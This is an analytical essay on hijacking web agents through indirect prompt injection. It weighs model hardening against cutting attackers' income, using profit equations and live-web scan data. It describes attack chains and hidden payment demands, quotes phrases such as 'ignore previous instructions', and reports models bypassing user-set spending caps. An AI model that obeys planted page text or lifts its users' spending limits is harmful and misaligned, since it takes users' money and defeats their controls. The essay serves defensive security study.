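# Controlling Web-Agent Hijacking Through Attacker Economics or Model Hardening

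## How web agents are hijacked, and the proposal to attack the attacker's income

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by searching, clicking, filling in forms, buying things and sending messages. A stranger who can write on one of those pages can plant instructions there in the hope that the agent will obey them instead of its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. When an injection makes the agent act for the attacker, the result is called agent hijacking. One response is to make the underlying models harder to fool. Another, which comes from research on email spam, is to target attackers' income.

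*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a web agent works in a loop. Software sends the content of the current page and the user's task to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The model returns one instruction, such as to press a certain button. The software carries it out and repeats the process on the changed page. What a hijacker can take depends largely on where the agent runs. Some agents run inside the user's own browser, with the user's accounts already open, while others run on a remote machine that holds none of the user's passwords.

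A web agent can be hijacked because it receives the user's task and the content of web pages in the same input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the agent's action at step t as aₜ = A(hₜ), where the history hₜ contains the user's task x followed by every page observed and every action taken, o₁, a₁ and so on up to the latest page oₜ. The agent has no reliable way to treat x as an instruction and the pages only as information, so someone who writes a product review controls part of the input that determines the agent's actions.

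SQL injection was a flaw of this kind in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Engineers fixed this by passing commands and data separately, so that the database can never run the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training can teach it to favor the user's words over a web page's, but a clever enough text may overcome that tendency. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever fix the flaw as completely as SQL injection.

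*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and observed that it takes little skill and money compared with earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, which could give attackers a commercial reason to try it. Shapira and colleagues needed only the ability to post on public websites. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single poisoned page can also reach every user whose agent retrieves it, so the attacker's effort need not grow with the number of victims. This favors mass attacks on many agents that are each worth little to the attacker. A targeted attack is instead prepared for one chosen victim whose agent is worth a great deal.

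### One hijacking, from planted text to spendable money

Suppose Dana asks her agent to find the right water filter for her refrigerator and order it for under $60. The agent can use her saved card. A hijacking for profit might then run as follows, and at each step some defender has a chance to intervene.

1. **Setting up.** The attacker registers a web address, builds a page that resembles a parts catalog and opens an account that can receive payments. Registrars, hosting companies and payment firms can each refuse him or close what he has opened.
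2. **Placement.** He pushes the page up the search results for the filter's model number. The search engine can push it down again or drop it.
3. **Reading.** Dana's agent opens the page. Text that no human visitor would see presents a $4 compatibility check as a normal part of ordering. The agent's developer can strip out hidden text, or run a filter over the page before the model reads it.
4. **Obeying.** The model treats the fee as part of Dana's task. Its developer can train it to ignore instructions that come from pages.
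5. **Acting.** The agent starts to pay. Its software can stop and ask Dana, or enforce a spending cap. A cap is only as good as its independence from the model: according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), nine of ten leading models that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.
6. **Payment.** The $4 passes from Dana's bank to the attacker's acquiring bank, the bank that receives card payments on a merchant's behalf. Either bank can decline it.
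7. **Cash-out.** The attacker moves the balance to where he can spend it and nobody can take it back. Until he gets that far, a bank can freeze the money.

The case is invented, but Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on a similar campaign that the security company Zscaler had found on the live web. The attackers had built fake documentation for a piece of programming software and raised its ranking in search results. Hidden text told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license key, which was bogus. Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 different models, and four of them paid. SC Media added that the researchers traced the operator to an account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with ten collections of files for similar websites. Some of these used copyright disputes or market analyses as the pretext for a small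 payment. The ten collections suggest that the operator was trying out a line of business, but they do not show that it earned anything.

OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a summary of Zscaler's findings, reports that the attackers also offered a choice of paying through the payment processor Stripe or in the cryptocurrency ether. Stripe can close an attacker's account, but nobody can close a cryptocurrency wallet in the same way or reverse a payment an agent has sent to it.

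Technical accounts of hijacking tend to end around step 5. Shapira and colleagues divide the attack into injection, perception, interpretation and execution. Brodt and colleagues use seven stages, which allow for attacks that persist in an agent's memory or spread to other systems, and they want defenses at each stage. Their last stage is the harmful act itself, such as an unauthorized transaction. An attacker in business still has to take further steps to turn that transaction into income. The monetization path is the full chain of steps that turns a hijacked agent into money or another gain, and it includes people and companies that have nothing to do with AI.

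Some ways to profit from hijacking an agent don't involve a stolen payment. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes two attacker aims. In control-flow hijacking, the agent leaves its task to do something else, such as wiring money. In outcome manipulation, the agent keeps to its task, but the attacker manipulates the result. Dana's attacker could have used outcome manipulation to steer the agent to an overpriced filter in his own shop. She would have received a filter from a merchant who does sell them, so her bank would have had no obvious reason to object.

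### The case for hardening

Model hardening is training or filtering that makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions. It works at steps 3 and 4, before anyone has lost anything.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company hardens the agent in its browser, Atlas. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a language model to write injections. Before settling on an injection, this attacking model can submit a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that work. One successful attack was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's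 resignation to the chief executive.

That example also shows an advantage of hardening. Nobody profits from a stranger's resignation letter, so pressure on payments would not prevent it, but a model that ignores the planted email is safe whatever the attacker's motive. A company can also deliver a hardened model to all of a product's users in one update, without cooperation from banks or foreign hosting companies. Hardening seems to stop many attacks. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most of the attacks the company has seen against ChatGPT try to extract secrets from a conversation, and that in most of the cases it knows of they fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. The known cases may overstate how well the training works, since a company is less likely to hear about an attack that succeeds quietly.

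OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams against humans and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve either. It is also skeptical of filters that try to sort malicious text from ordinary text, because the better injections now resemble a plausible work email, and recognizing one is about as hard as recognizing a lie. It promises instead to keep raising "the cost of exploitation", which is already an economic claim. If hardening is a way of making attacks expensive, it is fair to ask how much expense it adds, and whether the same effort would add more at another point in the attack.

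### The case for attacking the income

Economic control means making attacks unprofitable. Defenders can raise the attacker's costs, close monetization paths or block payments. A spending cap that the model cannot change is also a form of economic control, though engineers usually think of it as ordinary security work, because it reduces what an attacker can earn by fooling the model without making the model harder to fool.

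The idea comes from Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and his collaborators. In ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage On the Spam Payment Trail* (2011), Savage dates it to 2006. His group had many technical successes against worms, viruses and floods of junk traffic, yet "the world wasn't getting any more secure." At the time he was reading a history of the drug war, which explained that cutting supply had failed because enforcers didn't understand the economics of distribution. He saw the same problem in his own field, where security researchers didn't understand how their opponents made money.

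An experiment on spam supported this. Savage's group inserted its own machines into Storm, a network of infected computers that sent advertisements for an online pharmacy, and changed the links in outgoing messages to lead to copies of the pharmacy's site. This let the group count how many messages ended in an attempted purchase. Mail systems dropped 75% of the messages immediately, filters caught most of the rest, and very few recipients clicked on what got through. The filtering worked well, but the group concluded that the volume of spam could still bring in significant revenue.

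In an interview with Bigelow (2011) in *Xconomist of the Week*, Savage argued that most large-scale attacks are commercial and that the businesses behind them have usually "priced in" the defenses. Infected American computers then sold for $100 per thousand, so a defender who found and cleaned a thousand of them closed a thousand security holes but cost the spammer only $100, too little to stop the business. Savage thought that filtering, blacklisting and taking down websites would never cost spammers enough, whereas their ability to accept credit cards had "no cheap substitute". When the group traced the spam trade from advertisement to delivery, the financial segment looked the most vulnerable, according to UCSD CNS's *Finding Weak Points in the Spam Economy*.

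Thomas, Huang and colleagues later extended the argument to internet crime in general in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*. They distinguish profit centers, where victims' money enters the underground economy, from support centers, which sell criminals what they need, such as fake accounts or infected machines. An attacker who buys these parts depends on all of them, some of which are fragile. For web agents, economic control does not have to wait for a technical solution to hijacking, which may not exist. Closing a fraudulent merchant's account also protects every agent that might have paid that merchant, including those that were never hardened.

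In the abstract of his talk *An Agenda for Empirical Cyber Crime Research*, Savage (2011) called his program "complementary" to technical defense, and he told Bigelow that the money spent on hardening systems was rightly spent. Thomas and colleagues likewise object to defenders who do nothing beyond protecting users and systems. The remaining disagreement is over where additional effort does the most good, and the answer could well differ between a $4 swindle and the theft of a company's files.

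### What counts as better control

Control is better if there are fewer attacks and if victims suffer less harm. Researchers most often report the attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants under stated test conditions. This rate does not measure how many people are trying to attack or how much harm each success causes.

The number of attacks and the amount of harm can move in opposite directions. If payment firms shut down every $4 fraud of the kind that caught Dana, thousands of attacks would disappear. But if one of the idle attackers then spent a month on a single company's agent and stole $400,000, total losses could rise. Hardening can have the opposite effect. Attackers who succeed a tenth as often may plant many more pages, so attempts rise while losses fall. If Dana gets her $4 back after the attacker has cashed out,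 her bank or some other firm bears the loss, and he has every reason to do it again.

The measured harm also depends on whose losses are counted. Wang and colleagues tested attacks in a simulated online shop and sorted them by whether they hurt the user, other sellers or the platform. In one outcome, which they call "stealthy parasitism," the attack succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task. For example, a planted review might steer an agent toward one of several decent products. The user is content with the purchase, so a count of user complaints would show no harm, and the sellers who lost the sale can't tell that an injection caused it.

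## The attacker's profit equation

An attacker who hijacks agents for a living continues only while income exceeds costs. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) applies a rule from direct mail to junk email. A campaign is profitable when the share of recipients who buy, multiplied by the profit per sale, exceeds the cost of delivering one message. In the paper's rough figures for direct mail, posting a million letters might cost $250,000 and bring in 21,500 replies, so the average reply must be worth more than about $12 for the mailer to make money. Similar arithmetic applies to a planted web page, but more steps have to succeed between delivery and income.

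### From exposure to income

For a mass attack, the attacker's expected profit is

profit = N(p·a·v·s − c) − F

| Term | Meaning | In the case of Dana's $4 fee |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of agents exposed to the planted text | agents that open the fake catalog page |
| p | chance that an exposed agent obeys | chance that the model treats the fee as part of the task |
| a | chance that an obedient agent has the authority the attack needs | chance that it has a saved card and may spend $4 |
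| v | value taken from each such agent | $4 |
| s | share the attacker keeps after blocks, reversals and laundering | what remains after declined payments, refunds and fees |
| c | cost per exposure | search-ranking work, divided by the number of visits |
| F | fixed cost, whatever the number of exposures | the web address, the page and the merchant account |

Each of the terms p, a, v and s applies only to the cases that remain after the term before it. So a is the share of obeying agents that have authority, which may differ from the share among all agents. If every agent in a laboratory test has a funded card, a is in effect 1, and the test's attack success rate will overstate how often the same text would earn money on the open web.

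The term s is easy to forget. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a working password still needs someone to forward the money in a form that can't be reversed. Sellers of stolen bank logins reportedly ask for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Herley also insists on counting every cost, including the search for victims, and on averaging the gain over all attacks, including failed ones. He argues that online attacks must cost more than the "practically nothing" many people assume, because otherwise attackers would run them against everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic.

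Setting the profit to zero gives N·p·a·v·s = N·c + F. Dividing both sides by N·a·v·s gives the break-even value of p:

p* = (c + F/N) / (a·v·s)

Below p*, the attack loses money. Reducing a, v or s raises p*, so the attacker needs a more easily hijacked model to break even.

Revenue is the product N·p·a·v·s, so halving any one of the last four terms halves it. The effect on the attacker's revenue is the same whether a developer halves the chance that the model obeys or a bank halves the amount he keeps. Hardening raises the cost of exploitation, as OpenAI puts it, in the sense that the cost per obedient agent, c/p, doubles when p halves.

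The equation gives no reason to prefer disrupting payments to hardening models, or the reverse. The choice depends on how much money and time defenders need to make each cut, and how much attackers need to undo it. A developer might spend months halving p, and an attacker might then restore it by rewording the page. A payment firm might close a merchant account in an afternoon, but the attacker could open another under a new name. The effect of the closure depends on his replacement cost, the money and time he needs to replace what he has lost. If a new account costs him $50, the closure does little more than add $50 to F. If opening one takes him three weeks, he earns nothing from the agents that obey his pages in the meantime.

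### A mass attack with thin margins

Suppose an attacker spends $5,000 on setup and then shows his text to a million agents at half a cent per exposure. One percent of them, or 10,000, obey it. Of those, 5%, or 500, are able to pay. Each pays $50, for a total of $25,000, and the attacker keeps 60%, or $15,000. After subtracting $5,000 for the exposures and $5,000 for the setup, his profit is $5,000.

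These numbers are invented, and real values of p vary widely between models, as they did in Zscaler's test. But the example shows that modest changes can make this kind of attack unprofitable. If p falls to 0.5%, the attacker's revenue drops to $7,500 and he loses $2,500. The same happens if s falls to 0.3. If the cost per exposure doubles to one cent, he breaks even. The break-even p is 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67%, so cutting any of the four revenue terms by a third eliminates his profit. Smaller cuts also combine. Taking 30% off both p and s leaves 49% of the revenue, which is slightly worse for him than halving either one.

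The attacker could try to make up for a lower p by planting more pages. At p = 0.5%, each exposure still brings in 0.75 cents and costs 0.5 cents, so four million exposures would restore his $5,000, while doubling the number of victims from 500 to 1,000. But Kanich and colleagues observe of spam that when each additional message is nearly free, the sender does best by sending as many as possible. Similarly, an attacker who could have bought four million exposures at half a cent each would have done so before anyone hardened the model. He can expand afterwards only if something else had been limiting him or if exposures get cheaper. Once p drops below a third of a percent, each exposure costs more than it earns, so he can't recover his profit by adding more.

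Halving p or s reduces the attacker's income by the same amount, but the effect on his victims can differ. If p is halved, 250 people lose a total of $12,500. If s is halved because launderers double their cut, 500 people still lose $25,000 for as long as the attacker continues. If s is halved because banks cancel payments and return the money, the victims get some of it back. The three cases become the same for victims only if the attacker quits, and he may take a while to notice that he is losing money.

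### What one spam campaign earned

The experiment inside the Storm network provides measured values for most of these terms. Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, Storm's operators sent 347,590,389 pharmacy advertisements through machines that Kanich and colleagues controlled. The messages brought 10,522 people to the copied pharmacy site, and 28 of them tried to buy something, for a total of $2,731.88. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages, at an average of about $98.

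The spammer probably didn't keep all of it. Such online pharmacies paid commissions of 40–50% to whoever brought in the customer, so s was about a half, and the spammer earned roughly $4 per million messages. Spammers who hired someone else to send their messages paid a little under $80 per million. At that price, a campaign of this size would have cost more than $25,000 and earned the spammer about $1,400. Hired delivery would have had to be some 20 times cheaper for the spammer to break even.

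Storm went on sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues think it most likely that Storm's owners were sending the ads for themselves, because the pharmacy messages went to practically the same mix of addresses as the messages that spread Storm, which only its owners had a reason to send. If so, the cost per message, c, was close to zero, and nearly all the cost was in the fixed cost, F, which the researchers guessed was the labor of two or three good programmers. The researchers' machines handled about 1.5% of the network, so the whole network might have sold $3.5 million of drugs a year. With c near zero, the break-even p is little more than F/N divided by the value of a sale, and N was in the billions, so Storm's owners could make a living despite the spam filters.

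The same experiment suggests that the terms trade off against each other, since an attacker can usually raise p by asking for less. Two other Storm campaigns asked people to run a free program, supposedly a greeting card, and succeeded between 45 and 70 times as often per message as the pharmacy did. Most visitors arrived within a day of the message, though a tenth took between a week and a month, so defenders who remove a site after two days are too late to prevent most of the income.

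The exact figures are uncertain. The copied site returned an error at checkout, so nobody knows how many of the 28 would have completed a purchase, and a count that small could easily have been 20 or 40 by chance. The group also warned strongly against applying its conversion rate to any other setting. Web agents are a very different setting because thousands may run on the same model, and a text that fools one will probably fool many others.

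### Why weak systems often go unattacked

Most people online take few precautions, and most come to no harm in a given year, even though nearly everyone has a weak link in their security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this through the economics of mass attacks. A mass attacker's revenue depends on the combined defenses of everyone he attacks, and the attack has to pay on average. In the paper's example, knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts it would open are worth.

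There are also too few attackers for every user to have a determined enemy. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* notes that even if two million people attacked others online for a living, two billion users would outnumber them by a thousand to one.

Attackers likewise use only a small share of the software flaws they could use. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of use by attackers appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals about 1.4% of the flaws published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The percentage compares two counts from the same period and doesn't track one set of flaws over time. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the eventual share will be higher. VulnCheck (2026) also followed the flaws published in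 2025 and found that attackers had used 1% of them by the end of that year, although programmers had written attack code for more than 10,000. Some of that code was AI-generated and didn't work.

Profit can't be the whole explanation for these low shares. Some flaws are in software that hardly anyone runs, some attacks go undetected, and the counts include attacks by spies, who don't need to make money. The number of attacks can also grow while the share stays low. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck's list for 2026 had grown to 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November, still about 1.4%, because the total number of flaws had passed 100,000. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch and work out how to attack unpatched systems. This would lower F and make it worthwhile to exploit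 flaws that weren't worth exploiting a year ago.

In the same way, attackers could start targeting agents they had previously ignored, without any change in the models. In the mass attack above, 5% of obedient agents were able to pay. If that share were 2%, the attacker would lose $4,000 and presumably stop. If users grew more trusting and it rose to 20%, he would make $50,000, ten times his original profit. A low number of attacks while few people let agents spend money is therefore weak evidence that the models are safe.

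### A targeted attack with repeated tries

The dog's name becomes worth finding out when one particular account holds enough. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker who spends effort on each victim must choose victims of well above average value. Such an attacker can also try the same victim many times, which changes the equation. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. He can rob the victim only once, so what matters is the chance of at least one success:

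profit = [1 − (1 − p)^k]·a·v·s − kc − F

Here c is the cost of one try. The authority term a is outside the bracket because the victim's agent either has the necessary access or lacks it, and trying again doesn't change that.

An attacker might target a company whose agent he has confirmed can pay suppliers, so a = 1. He could take $2 million and expects to keep 30% of it. The model is well hardened, with p at only 0.1%, but he plans to spend $50,000 on preparation and then send 500 messages at $20 each. His chance of at least one success is 39%, which gives him an expected income of about $236,000 and an expected profit of about $176,000. Most of the time he will lose the $60,000 he spent, so the attack suits someone who has money to risk.

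| Change | Mass attack | Targeted attack, 500 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $176,000 |
| p halved | −$2,500 | $73,000 |
| s halved | −$2,500 | $58,000 |
| c doubled | $0 | $166,000 |
| F doubled | $0 | $126,000 |

No change in the table makes the targeted attack unprofitable. To reduce it to break-even, hardening would have to cut p nearly fivefold, to about 0.02%, whereas a cut of one third was enough for the mass attack. Alternatively, s would have to fall from 30% to under 8%.

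Halving p also hurts the attacker less than halving s. His chance of at least one success falls from 39% to 22%, which is still slightly more than half the original chance, and the gap widens once he can choose how often to try. He maximizes his profit by continuing until another try adds less than $20 to his expected income. Before any new defense, that means about 3,400 tries and an expected profit of $462,000. With p halved, he makes about 5,400 tries and expects a profit of $402,000. With s halved, he stops at around 2,700 tries and expects $176,000. He can offset most of the hardening by trying more often, but that doesn't change how much of the money he keeps.

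These calculations assume that the tries are independent and that p stays constant, but both assumptions can fail. A model that refuses one message because of its training will probably refuse the next 499 if they resemble it. In the extreme case, 500 near-copies amount to a single try, with an expected income of $600 against costs of $60,000. On the other hand, the attacker can learn by studying each refusal and revising his message, or he can practice on his own copy of the agent, much as OpenAI's attacking model practiced on a simulator, and send the victim only the version that worked. Then p rises with every attempt, and a low success rate on first attempts is a poor guide to the success rate on later ones.

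Thousands of strange messages to one company's agent are also hard to overlook, and someone may block the sender or disconnect the agent long before the attacker reaches his preferred number of tries. Even with the same model and payment system, his expected profit is only about $5,000 if he is stopped after 100 messages, and he expects to lose more than $20,000 if he is stopped after 50.

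## What injection attacks found on the live web try to gain

The profit equation applies only to attackers who want money, so cutting income can deter only them. Several research teams have searched the public web for planted instructions, and most of those they found would have earned the people who planted them no money even if every agent had obeyed.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added a few thousand results from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines. Security articles often quote the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the 31,206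 matches, partly in groups of similar cases, and confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for an AI system.

In Common Crawl, about eight pages per million and about one host in 87,000 contained injections. Across all the sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common one tells the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections themselves. About half were in HTTP headers, the metadata a server sends with a page, so an agent that reads only the page never sees them.

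Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. The counts below total more than 15,387 because one injection can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | do not reuse personal details or train on this text |
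| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | drop the current task and do something else |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | recommend this product, or write only praise |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Payment theft has no category of its own, though some attempts may be among the unclear cases. The largest group with an obvious commercial motive is reputation manipulation, at about 10% of the injections. Attackers can profit from promoting a product or a source even if the agent never pays them. Data theft makes up less than 0.1%. Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and the other four targeted other secrets.

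The search could find only text that resembled known injections. A page like the fake parts catalog that fooled Dana's agent, which presents a fee as a normal part of ordering, could contain none of the 3,963 phrases. The search also missed pages that show their injection only to AI agents, as well as instructions inside images. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. For profitable attacks, the count may be far below the true number, because a thief has more reason to avoid well-known phrases than a site owner who wants to annoy bots.

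The team also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats. The models obeyed in about 1.6% of the 5,200 runs. The rate was 3.9% when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% when the page kept its HTML markup, which can reveal that a passage is invisible to human readers. Small models given plain text obeyed 8% of the time. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

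The models were asked to summarize the page and could not pay anyone, so the 8% is not a value of p, the chance that an exposed agent obeys, for an attack on Dana's card. A model might be more careful with money than with the wording of a summary. But a fee can pass for part of a shopping task more easily than a string of random numbers can pass for part of a summary.

### Google's scan

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, 2026) searched several monthly editions of the same archive, each with 2–3 billion pages, and also started from known phrases. Gemini then classified each match by purpose, and people reviewed the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion in search results or attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious categories were data theft and destruction,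 such as commands to delete all of a user's files. There was again no category for payments.

Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and a handful of people experimenting could account for the smaller increase. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a search of public pages would not find invoice fraud aimed at agents that read email.

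Google expects attacks to increase because attackers generally weigh costs against benefits. Injections used to be difficult, and a hijacked system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Newer agents are more valuable targets because they can do more, and attackers are using AI to automate their work. These changes raise a and v in the profit equation and lower c and F, so attacks could become profitable even if models don't become any easier to fool.

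### Requests for money

Security companies have found a few injections that do ask for payment. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases, four of which sought a payment:

- A script told agents to sign the user up for a paid "pro plan".
- A site with 3D models directed them to a donation page at Stripe.
- A supposed running blog wanted them to buy shoes for $45.
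- Two related sites told them to send $5,000 through PayPal.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026), written for the security company Forcepoint, describes ten cases. Two sought money, one with the same PayPal request and the other by asking for a Stripe donation on a different site. The rest included pranks, self-promotion, attempts to block AI readers and a command to delete files. One injection demanded a secret API key, a kind of password for software, but also told the AI not to reveal "the flag". A flag is the prize in many hacking competitions, so this may have been part of a puzzle.

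These cases are examples, so four in twelve is not an estimate of how common such attacks are. In Unit 42's wider data, the most common aims were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unauthorized payments were not in the top three, so their share was at most 9.5%.

It is also hard to tell how serious some of the requests were. Sewani considers the $5,000 injection a weapon ready for use because it gives an exact amount, a link and step-by-step instructions. But an exact amount takes no effort to write, and a thief trying to hide would be unlikely to use a PayPal account with the same name as one of the two websites, so the injection could just as well be a joke. The requests involving the pro plan and donations may come from pushy site owners who do offer something.

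In the most elaborate attack that Unit 42 found, a page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake comments, contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Some of the text was invisible, some was in code and some repeated the instruction in several languages. Any money would have come from people who saw the approved advertisement, not from an agent. Unit 42 knew of no ad-checking system in use that such an attack had fooled. Payment intervention could still work against this kind of scam, since the seller has to collect the buyers' money somehow.

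### The $3 license

The clearest attempt to earn money from agents is the fake software license that Mascellino reported in July 2026. According to Zscaler's own post, the attacker invented a library (a package of reusable code) for the programming language Python, called requests-secure-v2. The attacker filled its documentation page with keywords so that agents looking for help installing software would find it.

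The demand for payment appeared twice where people wouldn't see it. One copy was in a block of text placed far off-screen. The other was in the page's structured data, a machine-readable description for search engines, which listed the $3 license as the fix for an error message. An agent that didn't use Stripe could send about 0.0012 ether to a fixed wallet address. The page then generated a fake key, so the agent had no immediate sign of fraud.

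Zscaler's test involved no real money. The company told the agent to operate independently and gave it no spending limit. Four of the 26 models paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3.

p is a share of agents, so it can't be inferred from the share of models alone, which was 4/26, or about 15%. If those four models ran 1% of the agents that opened the page, and always paid, p would be 1%. If they ran half of the agents, it would be 50%. In the test, the authority term a was also 1, because every agent could pay and had no limit.

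These differences matter a lot at $3 a sale. Suppose the attacker spent $500 on his websites, pays nothing more per visit and keeps 85% of each payment, or $2.55. He needs 196 payments to break even. The table shows how many agents would have to open his page under different assumptions.

| Share of exposed agents that obey (p) | Share of those that can pay (a) | Visits needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
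| 15%, as if every model were equally common | 100%, as in the test | about 1,300 |
| 15% | 5% | about 26,000 |
| 1.5% | 5% | about 260,000 |

Even 26,000 visits may be hard to get for the documentation of a library that doesn't exist, although the keywords also targeted more general questions about installing software.

The low price probably helps the seller, since $3 fits under most spending caps and may seem too little to bother the user about. But he needs about 1,667 payments to take in as much as someone who gets a single payment of $5,000.

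There is no public evidence that the scheme made money from agents. The wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Stripe would know whether anyone paid by card. All the agent payments Zscaler described took place in its own test, although the title of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* (2026) could suggest real losses.

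The attacker may not have needed payments from agents to cover the cost of the site, because human developers who opened the page saw the same two ways to pay. Once the scam for people existed, adding the hidden text cost almost nothing, so it was worth doing even if only a few agents paid. An injection on a live page is therefore weak evidence that injections can support a business on their own.

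The same attacker was probably behind the running blog that Unit 42 described, since Zscaler linked the site to his GitHub account. The hidden text there was much cruder. It was written as a system override, with a warning that the agent would fail a test unless it bought the shoes immediately. If he wrote it before the Python page, his technique was improving. The mention of a test means he could have been experimenting on agents rather than trying to make money from them.

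The three companies found five apparent attempts to make agents pay, counting him once. Three used Stripe, one used PayPal and one led to the site's own subscription page. Only his pages also offered cryptocurrency. Stripe and PayPal could have refused most of these payments, which is encouraging for payment intervention. But five cases are very few, and they don't show what the others would do if Stripe refused their payments.

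Zscaler's post also covers a website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. The site contained hidden text, aimed at AI systems, that described it as the official site. Zscaler removed the agent's payment tools, since the site contained nothing about payments, and asked the same 26 models which addresses they trusted. Two models got it wrong, as SecurityWeek reported, but under different conditions. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was shown with other sources but without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was shown alone. None of the 26 models made the mistake when the real site was included for comparison. Any money would have had to come later, from someone who trusted the fake site because an AI had recommended it.

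### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have started selling tools to make injections. *Notes from Underground* (2026), a study of closed criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, found generators for malicious emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. In one example, a meeting invitation appears in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it. An AI assistant that summarizes the invitation reads hidden instructions to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. A PDF contains an instruction to email all spreadsheets to the attacker, and the image description in a web advertisement contains a hidden instruction to steal passwords.

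These tools were still experimental. Proofpoint considered it debatable whether an agent would process the order in the PDF as intended, because of its position in the file. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) also reports that it was uncertain how consistently agents would respond to the hidden text. The security company Rapid7 has found little independent verification of what many criminal AI tools can do, so the advertisements are better evidence of what sellers think buyers want than of what the tools achieve.

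The attacks in these examples try to obtain files and passwords, not payments. A buyer who obtained them would still have to sell them or use them to get money, and each extra step reduces s, the share he keeps. If he ran the $3 license scheme instead, he would need 59 paying agents a month to cover the subscription. That number is low for someone whose pages get a lot of traffic, but the subscription price doesn't show whether any customer has earned it back.

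### Low profit or low skill

Very little of the observed activity includes a step where the attacker collects money. The two large scans had no category for payments, and security companies reported only the five apparent attempts, none of which is documented to have earned money from an agent. The scam advertisement was also meant to collect money, but from human buyers. Closing payment accounts would therefore affect only a small part of what researchers have found. Most of the rest does little damage, and nobody knows how much profitable activity the searches missed.

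Most of the crudeness can be explained without appealing to profit or skill. A site owner who wants a bot to return random numbers has no reason to disguise the request. Repeated phrases don't necessarily point to organized crime either. Sewani sees shared templates as a sign of organized tooling, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) noted that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. One template in Khodayari and colleagues' data, an instruction for AI systems to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Nobody profits directly from that, and site owners may have copied it from one another.

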